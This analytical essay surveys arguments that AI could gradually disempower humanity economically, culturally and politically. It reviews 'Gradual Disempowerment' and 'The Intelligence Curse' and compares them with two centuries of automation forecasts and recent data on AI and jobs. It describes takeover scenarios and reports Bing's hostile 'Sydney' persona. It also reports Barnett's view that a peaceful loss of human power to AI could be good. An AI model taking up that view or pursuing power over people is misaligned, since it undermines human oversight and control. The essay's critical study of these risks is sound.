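An office worker can buy coffee near her desk because growers, lorry drivers and baristas want wages, and she can pay for it because somebody wants her work. Household spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, so what firms produce depends largely on what people like her want. If AI did the work, money would no longer go mainly to workers, and what firms produce would depend less on what they want.

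People also steer the economy deliberately by striking, boycotting companies and refusing to work in industries they consider harmful. An industry that struggles to recruit because people object to it on moral grounds could run on AI instead. Kulveit and colleagues make this point and add, in half a line of the same sentence, that unions would lose leverage, which is the subject of Wright's and Silver's work.

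The paper gives several reasons why firms would adopt AI quickly. A firm can run as many copies of a trained system as it can pay for, whereas a person takes years to train. Employers also have to pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for people, but few such obligations apply to AI. Expectations could speed up adoption further. If enough students decide against radiology because they expect AI to read scans before they qualify, hospitals will run short of radiologists and have to buy the AI. The paper's simplified graph, inspired by simulations by the economists Korinek and Suh, shows wages rising for a while before they collapse.

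In relative disempowerment, almost all economic activity might serve purposes that people neither chose nor understood, even if they lived well. In absolute disempowerment, firms run by AI outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Food could then become unaffordable because farmland would be expensive, even as cheap AI thinking made entertainment almost free.

### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a population of ideas, habits and stories that compete to spread. Until now, these have all depended on people to survive and spread. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear when their community fails, which limits the damage it can do. AI systems could sustain such an ideology without human followers, which would remove this limit.

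Their example is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in early 2023 began to present itself as "Sydney", an emotionally volatile character that was sometimes hostile to users. People posted their conversations with it, newspapers reported on them, and these texts became training data for later models. Models from other companies will now behave like Sydney after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

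Another worry is that AI could produce new versions of spam, online radicalisation and addictive social media faster than anyone could adapt, when people took decades to learn to cope with the existing ones. Unlike most friends, AI also offers unlimited affection and patience.

"Gradual Disempowerment" uses Indigenous peoples in North America as an example of relative disempowerment in culture. Many Indigenous artists now make more elaborate work and reach a wider audience than ever, yet their cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live. Human culture as a whole could likewise flourish but have little effect on the direction of the wider culture.

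The claim about culture is the hardest part of the argument to test. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that culture both reflects and shapes what people want. If people came to prefer AI companions to friends, one could call that either a loss of control or a change of taste.

### The state

A state needs people to pay taxes, staff its army and police, and run its offices and courts. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, educating citizens would no longer raise revenue. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to a rentier state, which is funded by oil or other resource income.

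Even a totalitarian government needs people to guard it. It can't treat its soldiers' families too badly, because the soldiers might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Autonomous weapons would remove this risk, and AI surveillance might let a government stop a protest before it began.

The discretion that officials and judges use when they apply the law also protects people. If AI drafted and interpreted the law, the law could become too complicated for anyone to challenge without another AI's help. Elections might continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law meant.

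### How one loss speeds another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections that can let these systems correct each other, as when a government regulates a harmful industry, can also do harm. For decades, tobacco companies used their profits to influence both the law and public opinion about smoking. A company that profits from replacing people with AI has a similar reason to fund politicians and media that favour replacement, and each success gives it more money for the next campaign.

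Even a policy that corrects one harm of automation can shift the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone a basic income, poverty falls, but citizens who used to fund the state now depend on it. The state gains power over them at the same time as they lose their economic leverage. This is awkward for post-work thinkers, because their main demand could reduce poverty while making people easier to control.

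Kulveit and colleagues call the overall risk substantial. They quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who sees a 50% chance, on top of other dangers from AI, that humanity will gradually hand over control after AGI arrives and go extinct as a result. He thinks the decisions leading to this would most likely be made between 2030 and 2040. His estimate is a personal judgement and doesn't come from a model that others could check.

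"Gradual Disempowerment" acknowledges that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent humans from losing influence in this way. It suggests measuring the problem first, for example by tracking AI's share of the economy separately from those of labour and capital, or the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. Governments could also require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI ownership of assets and tax income from AI. The paper argues that such rules would buy time at best. The more a rule cuts into profits, the more firms gain by evading it, and countries that adopt it may fall behind those that don't. The paper cites Dafoe and MacInnes on how competition constrains what states can choose. It also favours developing AI delegates that represent individual people, and research into keeping a whole society aligned.

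### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) begins with a scenario in which companies gradually replace their employees with AI. An AI system released in 2030 does a junior analyst's work faster and better for $10,000 a year, a saving of at least 80%. Most firms first hire fewer graduates, then none, without dismissing anyone. They later use a recession or a bad quarter as an excuse for layoffs, and better systems take over the work of one level of management after another. Eventually only the top executives remain, and a few boards replace them with AI too.

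"The Intelligence Curse" uses the term "pyramid replacement" for AI displacing a firm's workers from the most junior upwards. It describes the last stage as its most speculative claim, and accepts that unions, regulation and sceptical managers could slow the process. The early stages are easier to believe because a firm can cut recruitment without confronting existing staff. Cutting recruitment also weakens a union without giving it a dismissal to fight.

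Drago and Laine argue that AGI would leave powerful actors with much less reason to invest in people. The Intelligence Curse compares this to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to neglect their citizens. Drago and Laine think AI would have a stronger effect than oil because oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to prepare their people for other work, and because an oil state still needs human soldiers and officials. They also try to explain two exceptions, Norway and Oman, which spent their oil money on their people.

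A common objection to the disempowerment argument is that people will always want humans to do some jobs. Proponents respond with the example of teachers. Most parents would probably prefer a human teacher, but the state funds schools partly because educated workers later pay taxes. If pupils will never earn a taxable wage, the state loses that reason to fund schools, whatever parents prefer. This response assumes that the state's other reasons for funding schools are weak. But parents also vote, and many states pay for the care of people who will never work again.

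In his earlier essay on capital after AGI, Laine was less concerned with poverty. He thought governments might well pay a basic income, and that the best outcome could resemble a richer and more unequal Norway. His main fear was that society would stop changing. Today it is surprisingly hard to buy talent. Jeff Bezos founded his rocket company, Blue Origin, two years before SpaceX existed and gave it much more funding for most of its history, but SpaceX still beat it. Talented people are hard to identify, and many of them care about things other than pay. But a company that owns an AI that is a brilliant researcher can make as many copies of it as it can afford to run.

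Someone who starts with ability but no money would therefore have no way to catch up with people who already own capital. Laine examined entrepreneurship, science, intellectual life and politics as possible remaining routes, and found politics the least affected. He considered democracy the best protection available, but noted that only about 13% of people live in a liberal democracy. Drago and Laine are more pessimistic about money in the later series, where they expect that by default most people will be unable to support themselves.

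### Avert, diffuse, democratize

Drago and Laine group their remedies under three verbs, one of which is "avert". They want to avert engineered pandemics, cyberattacks and rogue AI because these are bad in themselves, and also because a frightened public might hand control of AI to a single authority. The Intelligence Curse therefore recommends defences that leave control of AI spread among many people, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, testing wastewater for new diseases and rewriting insecure software.

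Drago and Laine use Marxism-Leninism as a warning. Lenin's theory gave the state temporary control of the economy and expected the state to wither away, but Stalin inherited a state that had no reason to give up that control. They think a national AGI project could go the same way. Their warning is about Lenin's theory of the state, not Marx's account of machinery, but it also applies to post-work plans that would put the machines under a single public owner.

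"Diffuse" means spreading AI widely and building tools that make people more productive instead of replacing them. Drago and Laine don't expect this to work forever, but they want to prolong the period in which companies need people so that more people can acquire skills, savings and a stake in the AI economy. In April 2025 they thought this period would last at least a few years, based partly on data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI can complete. If the trend at the time continued, AI would take almost seven years to manage month-long software tasks with 80% reliability. METR has since measured faster progress, so the period may be shorter than they hoped.

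In the longer run, they imagine that each person will have an AI agent closely fitted to her judgement and taste. The agent would earn money for her, and the state would tax her rather than the agent. The plan works only if her judgement improves the agent's work. If it doesn't, a large company could run a million similar agents more cheaply, and she would earn little more than the rent on her computer. They also propose banning AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards.

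"Democratize" includes campaign finance reform, stronger anti-corruption laws, faster courts, and AI that shows politicians in detail what voters want. Drago and Laine also say governments should prepare for a time when most people have no economic value to them. They suggest a public fund that owns a stake in highly automated companies and must pay out a fixed percentage to citizens, or a constitutional duty for the government to meet basic needs.

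### Elites without needs, or nobody in charge

If one family came to own every data centre, Drago and Laine would ask what reason it had to feed anyone else. Kulveit and colleagues would also ask whether the family understood what its companies were doing and could stop them. Kulveit and colleagues accept that power might pass to a small group, but think other writers have already focused on this danger.

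A public fund that reliably paid every citizen would therefore address much of Drago and Laine's worry. It would do less to address the worry of Kulveit and colleagues, because the fund's managers might not understand the companies they owned, and citizens would depend on the state that ran the fund. The two works are still closely related. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, reviewed an early draft of Drago and Laine's series, which borrows the idea of AI advocates for citizens from his group.

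Both arguments extend well beyond employment, because people can withhold more than their work.

| Role | What people can withhold now | What could replace them |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | Work, by striking or leaving | AI systems and robots |
| Soldiers and police | Obedience, by refusing an order or standing aside | Autonomous weapons and automated surveillance |
| Officials and judges | Cooperation, by using their discretion | Automated administration and AI-drafted law |
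| Taxpayers | Revenue and voluntary compliance | Taxes on AI companies |
| Consumers | Their custom | Trade among companies and states |
| Audiences and artists | Attention, and the retelling that keeps ideas alive | AI systems that create and pass on culture |

Labour-process theory and research on worker power deal mainly with employees. An American docker who lost his job to containers in 1970 had lost his leverage over the port, but he could still vote, the government still wanted his taxes, and the army could still draft his son. According to the AI disempowerment argument, these other kinds of leverage would weaken at about the same time as workers' leverage over their employers.

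Kulveit and colleagues did not take this argument from Marxists. They cite neither Marx nor Braverman, but they do cite the economists Korinek and Stiglitz on AI and unemployment, Charles Tilly on how war and taxation shaped European states, and Leggett on corporate capitalism.

### Doubts about the slow economic story

One online reader of *The Intelligence Curse* doubted its comparison of AI to oil, arguing that Norway and Congo differ in far more than their institutions. One of the work's two writers replied by citing research on how a state's sources of revenue shape its government.

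The same reader also objected to the timing, arguing that an AI that could do every job could also do the work of weapons makers, so the world would face extreme danger before mass unemployment. The reply accepted the premise and pointed out that the series devotes a whole section to preventing catastrophes. It added that the intelligence curse would never arrive if a misaligned superintelligence killed everyone in the near future, but that somebody should plan for what comes next in case that doesn't happen.

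A related criticism was that coups, propaganda and lobbying work faster than economic incentives and deserve attention first. The writer replied that coups and lobbying become much easier once the public has no economic role. This is plausible for coups, since a general strike can defeat a coup only if the plotters need the strikers' labour. The writer conceded that the series neglects propaganda and culture, and referred readers to *Gradual Disempowerment* for both.

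### If every AI served its owner

Critics of *Gradual Disempowerment* asked why people would lose control if engineers had learned to make AI systems do what their users want. A shareholder with a capable and faithful AI could ask whether she was losing control of her company. The AI would answer truthfully and suggest what to do, and she would follow the advice out of self-interest. Some people could therefore stay in charge even if people didn't cooperate with each other. The critics accepted that most people might lose their jobs and that wealth could be extremely unequal, but not that all humans would lose power. One of the paper's co-authors agreed that the paper hadn't addressed this objection directly, and thought there was a chance that faithful AI would be enough to keep humans in control.

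Defenders of the paper gave several replies. Organisations, not individuals, develop and run most AI, so an AI that faithfully serves a ministry may do little for the minister, let alone the public. A company whose managers take a day to weigh advice may lose to one whose AI decides in seconds. An obedient AI also can't make its user wise, and if she prefers not to think about a distant problem, it may respect that wish until the problem arrives. A dangerous race would continue if only half the world's governments let their AI systems negotiate a treaty to slow it down.

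These replies better explain how most people could lose power than how everyone could. A rich owner has good reason to get sound advice and to keep the authority to act on it. But a world run by a few well-advised owners is very close to the one Drago and Laine fear. Even if the critics are right, people outside that group would still face a danger, though a different one.

Critics also complained that the paper leaves out too many steps. They wanted to know how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and why no politician would win an election by promising to feed starving voters instead of building more data centres. They asked for one concrete story, believable at every step, that ends with AI systems in control rather than shareholders, dictators or corrupt officials.

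In the same discussion, a co-author sketched a scenario to explain why a whole civilisation, and not just each AI system, might need aligning. A government starts to use an AI slightly more capable than people, and factions fight over whether its instructions should favour world peace or the national interest. The instructions end up as a muddle of both. The factions keep rewriting them, the system drifts towards expanding one power structure, and everyone outside that structure permanently loses influence. The scenario is believable, but its factions are human and one of them seems to win. It describes a government that serves most of its citizens badly, which falls short of the paper's stronger claim.

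One critic argued that even mildly generous owners could afford to keep everyone alive, because feeding everyone would cost about 1% of world output and that share would shrink as AI made the world richer. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that food prices could rise if AI companies bid for the same land and energy. The critic's figure also covers only food, and people need much more than that.

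### Would losing power be so bad?

The Intelligence Curse argues that power will still matter even if AI makes everyone very rich. Drago and Laine agree that great wealth would make losing power less harmful. But they see no level of wealth at which rivalry or greed would stop, since tensions between states have risen even though the world is richer than ever. They also think it unwise for people to rely on any arrangement that leaves them without power.

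Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher whose work on falling wages Drago and Laine cite, goes further and argues that a peaceful loss of human power could be good. He compares this to the aristocracy's loss of influence in the industrial revolution, which few people regret. Many aristocrats stayed comfortable, and most other people became better off. He argues that humans could likewise live on property and investments, as retired people do now. The law could protect them, as it already protects each person from the far greater power of everyone else combined. He adds that AI systems might have experiences that matter morally, in which case an impartial observer should count their gains as well as our losses.

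Critics asked why AI systems would obey such laws once they no longer needed people. Chimpanzees could not have written a law that kept humans out of their forests. Barnett's reply about the law also assumes that courts would go on protecting people when AI systems drafted and interpreted the law, which Kulveit and colleagues dispute. If AI managed investments better than people, its share of all property could grow until humans owned very little.

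Another difficulty with the comparison to aristocrats is that they lost power in the industrial revolution to other humans, who needed the same food and air and so had reason to keep both available. Beren Millidge, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, draws the opposite lesson from the same history, because the English landowners started with most of the wealth and still lost power.

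## Did earlier predictions of lost work and falling wages come true?

Writers have predicted for two centuries that machines would impoverish workers or put them out of work. Some of these predictions were about wages and others about the number of jobs, and several had no time frame. Critics also count some forecasts as failures even though nobody made them.

### What Marx predicted about wages

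Immiseration is the claim that workers become worse off as capitalism develops. In the absolute version, their real wages or living conditions deteriorate. In the relative version, they fall behind the owners, which can happen even as their living standards rise. If output per worker doubles and real wages rise by half, workers can buy more than before but receive only three-quarters of their former share of output.

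Marx held both versions. In the *Communist Manifesto* (1848), he and Friedrich Engels stated the absolute version, writing that the modern labourer sinks ever deeper and becomes a pauper. The relative version appears in *Wage Labour and Capital*, lectures from 1847 that he published in 1849, where he compared the worker to the owner of a small house who is content with it until somebody builds a palace next door. In an 1865 address, he still thought that capitalism generally tended to push wages down.

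By the time he published *Capital* (1867), Marx accepted that real wages could rise while the worker's share fell. He now claimed that the worker's situation gets worse as capital accumulates, "be his payment high or low". This claim is harder to refute with wage figures because it also covers exhaustion, long hours and insecurity. In 1875 he attacked German socialists for adopting the "iron law of wages", which held that pay could never stay above subsistence for long. Engels went further in 1891, when the German Social Democrats drafted a programme saying that workers' misery was growing. He objected that workers' organisations might check its growth, though he was sure that insecurity would increase.

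### Engels' pause

Engels described English workers' poverty in 1845, near the end of a long period in which output grew much faster than pay. Allen (2009) named the period after him in *Engels' pause*. Between 1780 and 1840, British output per worker rose by 46% and the average real wage by 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%.

Allen's annual growth rates show when wages stalled:

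| Period | Output per worker, growth per year | Real wage, growth per year |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

The prediction of absolute immiseration therefore failed for Britain. Wages began to rise at about the time the *Manifesto* appeared, and kept rising for the rest of the century. Relative immiseration describes the decades before 1848 well. Labour's share of national income fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to around half in the mid-nineteenth, while the rate of profit roughly doubled. But labour's share had recovered to its earlier level by about 1900.

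Economists dispute the size of the pause. Gregory Clark thinks wages grew faster and output more slowly than Allen's sources suggest, which would mean workers gained more than owners did. Allen finds Clark's figures unconvincing. The technology think tank ITIF (2020) cites newer estimates by Nicholas Crafts, in which wages rose by 12% and output per worker by 16% between 1770 and 1820. On those figures, wages grew slowly mostly because productivity did, but the comparison leaves out the last of the three decades in which Allen finds no wage growth.

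Allen explains the pause and its end with a model of saving and investment. New machines raised the demand for capital, which raised profits, and owners invested much of what they earned. Around the middle of the century the stock of capital caught up with what the technology required, and wages began to grow with productivity. In this model employers pay workers what an extra worker adds to output, so bargaining power plays no part. The model fits the data well, but leverage may still have mattered, since unions grew and more men got the vote in the same decades that wages rose.

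The average wage also hides people who never recovered. Acemoglu and Johnson point out that a smaller number of power-loom workers displaced several hundred thousand skilled weavers within a few decades. A weaver who was 20 in 1800 would have been 60 by the time the average wage was clearly rising, and the gains would have been in other trades.

### Forecasts of the end of work

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the British economist John Maynard Keynes popularised the term "technological unemployment", by which he meant that people were finding ways to save labour faster than they found new uses for it. He called this a temporary phase. He expected that by 2030 living standards in the leading economies would be four to eight times as high, and that three hours' work a day, or fifteen a week, would be enough for most people. Income per person in Britain and the United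 States has already reached that range, but full-time workers in both countries still work more than twice the hours he predicted. Keynes overestimated how much of the gain people would take, or be able to take, as free time.

In March 1964 a more alarmed group of American academics and activists sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*, whose signatories included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal. They argued that computers combined with self-regulating machines would allow almost unlimited production with less and less labour, and they asked for a guaranteed income. They gave no deadline but thought the change had begun. US unemployment then fell from 5.2% in 1964 to 3.5% in 1969, helped by tax cuts and spending on the Vietnam War.

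The American writer Jeremy Rifkin repeated the warning in *The End of Work* (1995). He judged that machines could replace more than 90 million of the 124 million people in the US labour force, and expected an economy almost without workers in the coming century. By 2019 about 157 million Americans had jobs. He was closer to the truth about factories, which lost more than four million jobs between 1995 and 2019, though imports from China explain part of that loss.

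*The Future of Employment* (2013), by the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, estimated that 47% of US employment was in occupations at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Frey, Osborne and a group of machine-learning researchers labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not. Frey and Osborne then trained a statistical model on descriptions of those jobs and applied it to 702 occupations. The resulting figure measures exposure, meaning what machines might become able to do, though it is often misquoted as a forecast of job losses. Frey and Osborne said explicitly that they were not estimating how many jobs would disappear, so the survival of those jobs doesn't refute them.

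Their estimate also didn't account for differences in tasks between jobs with the same title. When Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) looked at what individual workers did, they put only about 9% of jobs in rich countries at high risk. Frey and Osborne assumed that creative and social work would resist automation longest, and gave application software development about a 4% chance of being automatable. Software developers now rank near the top of standard measures of exposure to generative AI. If Frey and Osborne misjudged which jobs were safe, their forecast may have been too optimistic about some workers, although critics mocked it as too gloomy.

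### Why work survived

Machines took over much of the work that people did in 1800 or 1930, but total employment grew. Economists usually give three reasons for this growth.

Many people moved into work that had not existed before. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) cites an estimate by David Autor and colleagues that about 60% of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles unknown in 1940. Among professionals the figure was 74%. A new title doesn't always mean new work, since census officials sometimes reorganise their lists. The growth of new work may also have slowed. Titles added during the 1990s accounted for 11.4% of labour in 2000, but titles added between 2000 and 2018, a period almost twice as long, accounted for 9.9% in 2018.

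New work often comes from new firms. Between 1982 and 1998, when computers spread through American offices, firms in their first year added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, while existing firms as a whole lost almost a million. By 1998, firms founded since 1978 employed 42% of everyone on a payroll. The difference arises partly because a firm in its first year can only add jobs, and these figures don't show that computers created the new jobs. Esposito and Zhang compare industries and find that those more exposed to automation clearly lost jobs at older firms by the early 1980s, but their estimates of the later gains at newer firms are too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

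Lower prices also raise demand. Suppose that 100 weavers make 10,000 yards of cloth and a new loom halves the labour in each yard. The mill needs 125 weavers if the lower price raises sales to 25,000 yards, but only 75 if sales rise to 15,000. Cloth was so expensive at first that demand grew enormously when the price dropped, and employment in mechanised weaving grew for decades. Later, when most people had enough clothes, further improvements cut jobs.

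The remaining reason is that machines usually do only part of a job, which makes the rest more valuable. An architect whose software does the drawing can spend more time with clients and take on more buildings. She earns more as long as clients want her and the software can't do the rest of her job.

### Robots and the labour share

These forces can keep national employment up while particular towns lose jobs. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo showed this in *Robots and Jobs* (2020), which covers 722 US local labour markets between 1990 and 2007. They estimated each area's exposure to robots from its mix of industries and how quickly each industry was adopting them. To avoid attributing the decline of factories to robots when it would have happened anyway, they used adoption in European industries to predict adoption in American ones.

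In an exposed area, one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people in work by about 0.4 percentage points and wages by nearly 0.8%, relative to other areas. Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates for the whole country are about half as large, at 0.2 points and 0.42%, because other areas gained from cheaper goods. The United States added roughly one robot per thousand workers in that period, so the national effect was a small net loss, concentrated in places that made cars and other heavy goods. In Germany, by contrast, Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found that new service jobs made up for the factory jobs that robots displaced.

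Of the available figures, the labour share currently looks worst for workers. The US business measure was 53.6% in the first quarter of 2026 and has averaged about 55.6% this decade, according to UA.News' *Labor's share of US output falls to record 52.8%*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first put the second quarter at 52.8%, but it must since have revised that figure upwards, because The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports the third quarter's 53.0% as the record low. A broader Commerce Department measure has also fallen. Workers' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), and 2026 could become the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of the country's income.

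Relative immiseration fairly describes the recent United States, where real pay has grown more slowly than output. But most of the fall in labor's share of US business output, which was above 60% around 2000, came before generative AI existed. Britain's labor share fell by a similar amount during Engels' pause and then recovered, so the record low in the US need not be permanent.

### The evidence on AI so far

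Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, use payroll records from ADP to follow 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month, up to June 2026. They rank occupations by how much of the work a language model could help with or do, and compare age groups. They find no widespread job losses. Total employment in their sample rose by about 6% after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to language models.

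People aged 22 to 25 did much worse. Since November 2022, their employment had fallen by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and risen by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with 15% lower a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and base pay hardly changed. Firms hired fewer young people but did not dismiss more of them. The "pyramid replacement" that Drago and Laine describe also starts with companies no longer recruiting junior staff.

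The losses were also concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Where people use it to help with their own work, employment was flat or rising. This is some of the best evidence that AI is involved. But exposed occupations employ more graduates, and when Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for education, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrinks from 18 points to 9 and is only weakly significant. Education might be the true cause, or it might be the reason AI can do these jobs, because language models are good at what people learn from books. They call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the decline.

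The main rival explanation is remote work. Young employees need supervision and learn from people sitting near them, so a firm whose staff work from home has less reason to hire beginners. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) tested this with 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. The jobs exposed to AI are largely the same ones suited to remote work, with a rank correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Considered separately, each factor predicts a fall of about five percentage points in juniors' share of new jobs, comparing an occupation well above the average with one well below it. When both are included in the analysis, remote work still predicts the fall, but the AI effect shrinks sharply and is often indistinguishable from zero.

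The two studies disagree even when they use the same measure of remote work. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues added Lambert and Schindler's measure to their payroll data, the gap narrowed only from 18 points to 15. They also argue that remote work would not explain why the losses are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. But the Harvard economist David Deming says in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out. AI and remote work may well both be contributing, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure how many young people have jobs, while Lambert and Schindler measure what share of new hires are juniors, using data that end in 2025.

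Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, studied people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer studying, including the class of 2026. They used the US government's monthly household survey and compared June to August 2026 with the same months in the previous four years, because graduates' unemployment is always nearly two percentage points higher in summer. Unemployment among these graduates did not spike in 2026, and it didn't rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who want a job but aren't actively looking adds almost two points to the rate but doesn't change the result.

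These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a graduate who can't find a programming job and works in a hotel instead lowers employment in exposed occupations without being unemployed. The payroll data partly fit this explanation. Employment among all 22- to 25-year-olds was only about 2% lower than in November 2022, since growth elsewhere made up for most of the lost jobs. The household survey is also too small to detect modest changes in such a narrow group.

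Evidence from other countries is just as mixed. In Germany, full-time employment of 20- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 14% between mid-2022 and early 2026, from about 279,000 to 239,000, while total employment in those occupations rose by 1.8%. ABC Color's *Los jóvenes, los primeros en notar el impacto de la IA* (2026) reports these figures from the ifo Institute, an economic research centre. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, finds that in France permanent hires of young people fell more in exposed occupations, but employment at firms that use AI intensively has changed little relative to employment at other firms.

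Eurofound, an EU agency, examined all 27 member states up to 2025 and found that AI had no disproportionate effect on the young. According to Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026), 30.3% of newly hired young people went into occupations that use AI heavily, compared with 27.7% in 2019. HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* reports figures from Canada's national statistics agency. Hiring of people under 30 fell more in jobs with little exposure to AI, from 4.0% to 3.3%, than in jobs AI might take over, from 3.2% to 3.0%.

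Large effects would be surprising this early, because many firms have only just begun to use AI. Employ America's *Don't blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment* cites a US Census Bureau survey in which 3.7% of firms reported using AI in September 2023. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok, both writing in August 2026, cite a rise from 18% to 22% over eight months. The bureau changed its question in between, so the later figures are not directly comparable with the earlier one, but under both versions most American firms reported no use of AI.

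Esposito and Zhang, who both work at the AI company micro1, find no relation between exposure to language models and job creation or loss at American workplaces up to early 2026. They admit that this result is consistent both with slow adoption, as their model predicts, and with AI having no effect on payrolls. In the model, a sudden gain in AI's efficiency immediately cuts hired hours by 4.6%. If the same gain is spread over seven years, hired hours fall by only a quarter of a percent and then recover.

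### Horses and the last task

The economist Wassily Leontief explained in 1983 why a good record might not last. He expected human labour to lose its importance in production, as horses lost theirs in farming once tractors arrived. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee report in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015) that the number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even as railways and the telegraph took over long-distance transport and messages. More trade meant more short trips that still needed horses. Then engines took over the short trips too, and by 1960 only about 3 million horses and mules were left.

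Someone who warned in 1850 that steam would replace the horse would have looked foolish for half a century. People have fared better than horses so far because they can do far more kinds of work and can learn new trades, but this protects them only while there are trades that machines can't do.

Pay could rise until shortly before it collapses. Suppose a product takes ten steps to make, and each step takes one person a day, so 100 workers make ten units a day. Once machines do five of the steps cheaply, the same workers can make 20 units a day. Once machines do nine steps, the workers can make 100 units a day, ten times as many as at the start. When a machine can also do the tenth step, nobody needs to pay a worker more than that machine costs.

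Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model this for a whole economy. They arrange tasks by complexity and let automation move up the scale. Automation lowers wages, while investment in machines that complement the remaining human tasks raises them, so wages depend on which happens faster. In the baseline scenario, automation reaches every task after 20 years. Wages grow slightly at first, then collapse before automation is complete. By then too few tasks remain to occupy everyone, so some people have to do work that machines can also do, and a worker earns no more than the capital that could replace her. Output eventually grows by 18% a year.

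If automation takes only five years, wages collapse after about three. In another scenario, a burst of automation makes wages collapse, but a long tail of difficult tasks remains, and wages recover once enough capital has accumulated. This looks rather like a more severe Engels' pause. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarises the simulations, adds that wages can fall even if some tasks are never automated. The simulations show that a collapse could follow a period of rising wages, but not how likely it is, because the timings are assumed rather than estimated.

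### Tests for the AI claim

The failed forecasts are compatible with the AI argument. New tasks, higher demand and complementarity protected workers because there was still work that machines couldn't do, and full substitution would remove all three protections. But if no past evidence can count against a claim, its supporters could excuse any number of failed predictions. Rifkin's supporters, for example, could still say he was merely early. Anyone who makes the AI argument should say in advance what they expect to see and how it would differ from another round of ordinary automation.

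| What to measure | If AI is like earlier machines | If full substitution is approaching |
|---|---|---|
| New kinds of work | Firms mostly hire people for it | Firms give it to AI from the start |
| Experienced workers in exposed jobs | Employment and pay hold up or grow | They follow the young into decline |
| People who lose their jobs | Other trades hire them within a few years | The trades they turn to are shrinking too |
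| Wages when workers are scarce | Employers raise them | They stay near the cost of the AI alternative |
| Strikes | Output falls | Output barely changes |

So far the observations on experienced workers fit the middle column. The last two rows measure leverage most directly. Researchers could start collecting that evidence now by recording how much production firms lose in strikes before and after they adopt AI. The AI claim would be hard to defend if AI could reliably do most office work, most firms used it, and a decade later employers were still competing for people to do tasks that hadn't existed before.

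Timing makes both job and wage data hard to interpret. Esposito and Zhang warn that official statistics can overstate displacement for years, because they count jobs lost at existing firms quickly and jobs at new firms late. They propose a "net reinstatement ratio" to track how far new work makes up for lost work. Wage data could instead understate the effect of automation, because in Korinek and Suh's baseline scenario wages are still growing a few years before they collapse.

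## Do political rights depend on being needed for work?

In a democracy, people who lost their jobs to machines could still vote for a share of what the machines produced. Both Marxists and writers on AI disempowerment doubt that votes alone would protect people for long, because they think people's influence over the state depends partly on the state's material need for them. Historians and social scientists have good evidence that this need helped people win rights. The AI argument also requires that people could lose rights they already have once the state no longer needs them, which is harder to show.

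### Soldiers, taxpayers and the vote

In the autumn of 1792, with France at war, its revolutionary government gave the vote to men without property. Until then, only "active" citizens, meaning independent men who paid enough tax, could vote. Wage earners could now vote if they swore to defend the nation, though servants, vagabonds and criminals still could not. According to Tilly, in *The Emergence of Citizenship in France and Elsewhere*, the revolutionaries justified the change largely by arguing that men who risked their lives for a government should help to choose it.

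Charles Tilly, an American sociologist and historian, thought most European states had followed a similar path. After about 1750 armies grew so much that rulers relied less on mercenaries and more on soldiers and taxes from their own populations. They needed officials in every district to raise both, whereas earlier kings had left much of the governing to nobles, guilds and judges who owned their posts. People resisted. In April 1793, when the village of Seysses near Toulouse had to supply recruits, an armed crowd called for killing all the "patriots", meaning supporters of the regime. Around 1800, almost every district in the south of France listed at least 30% of its conscripts as missing.

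Rulers crushed some of this resistance and bargained over the rest, and the bargains gradually became rights that officials had to respect. Nobody planned this outcome, and Tilly argued in another essay that rulers hadn't even intended to create national states when they went to war.

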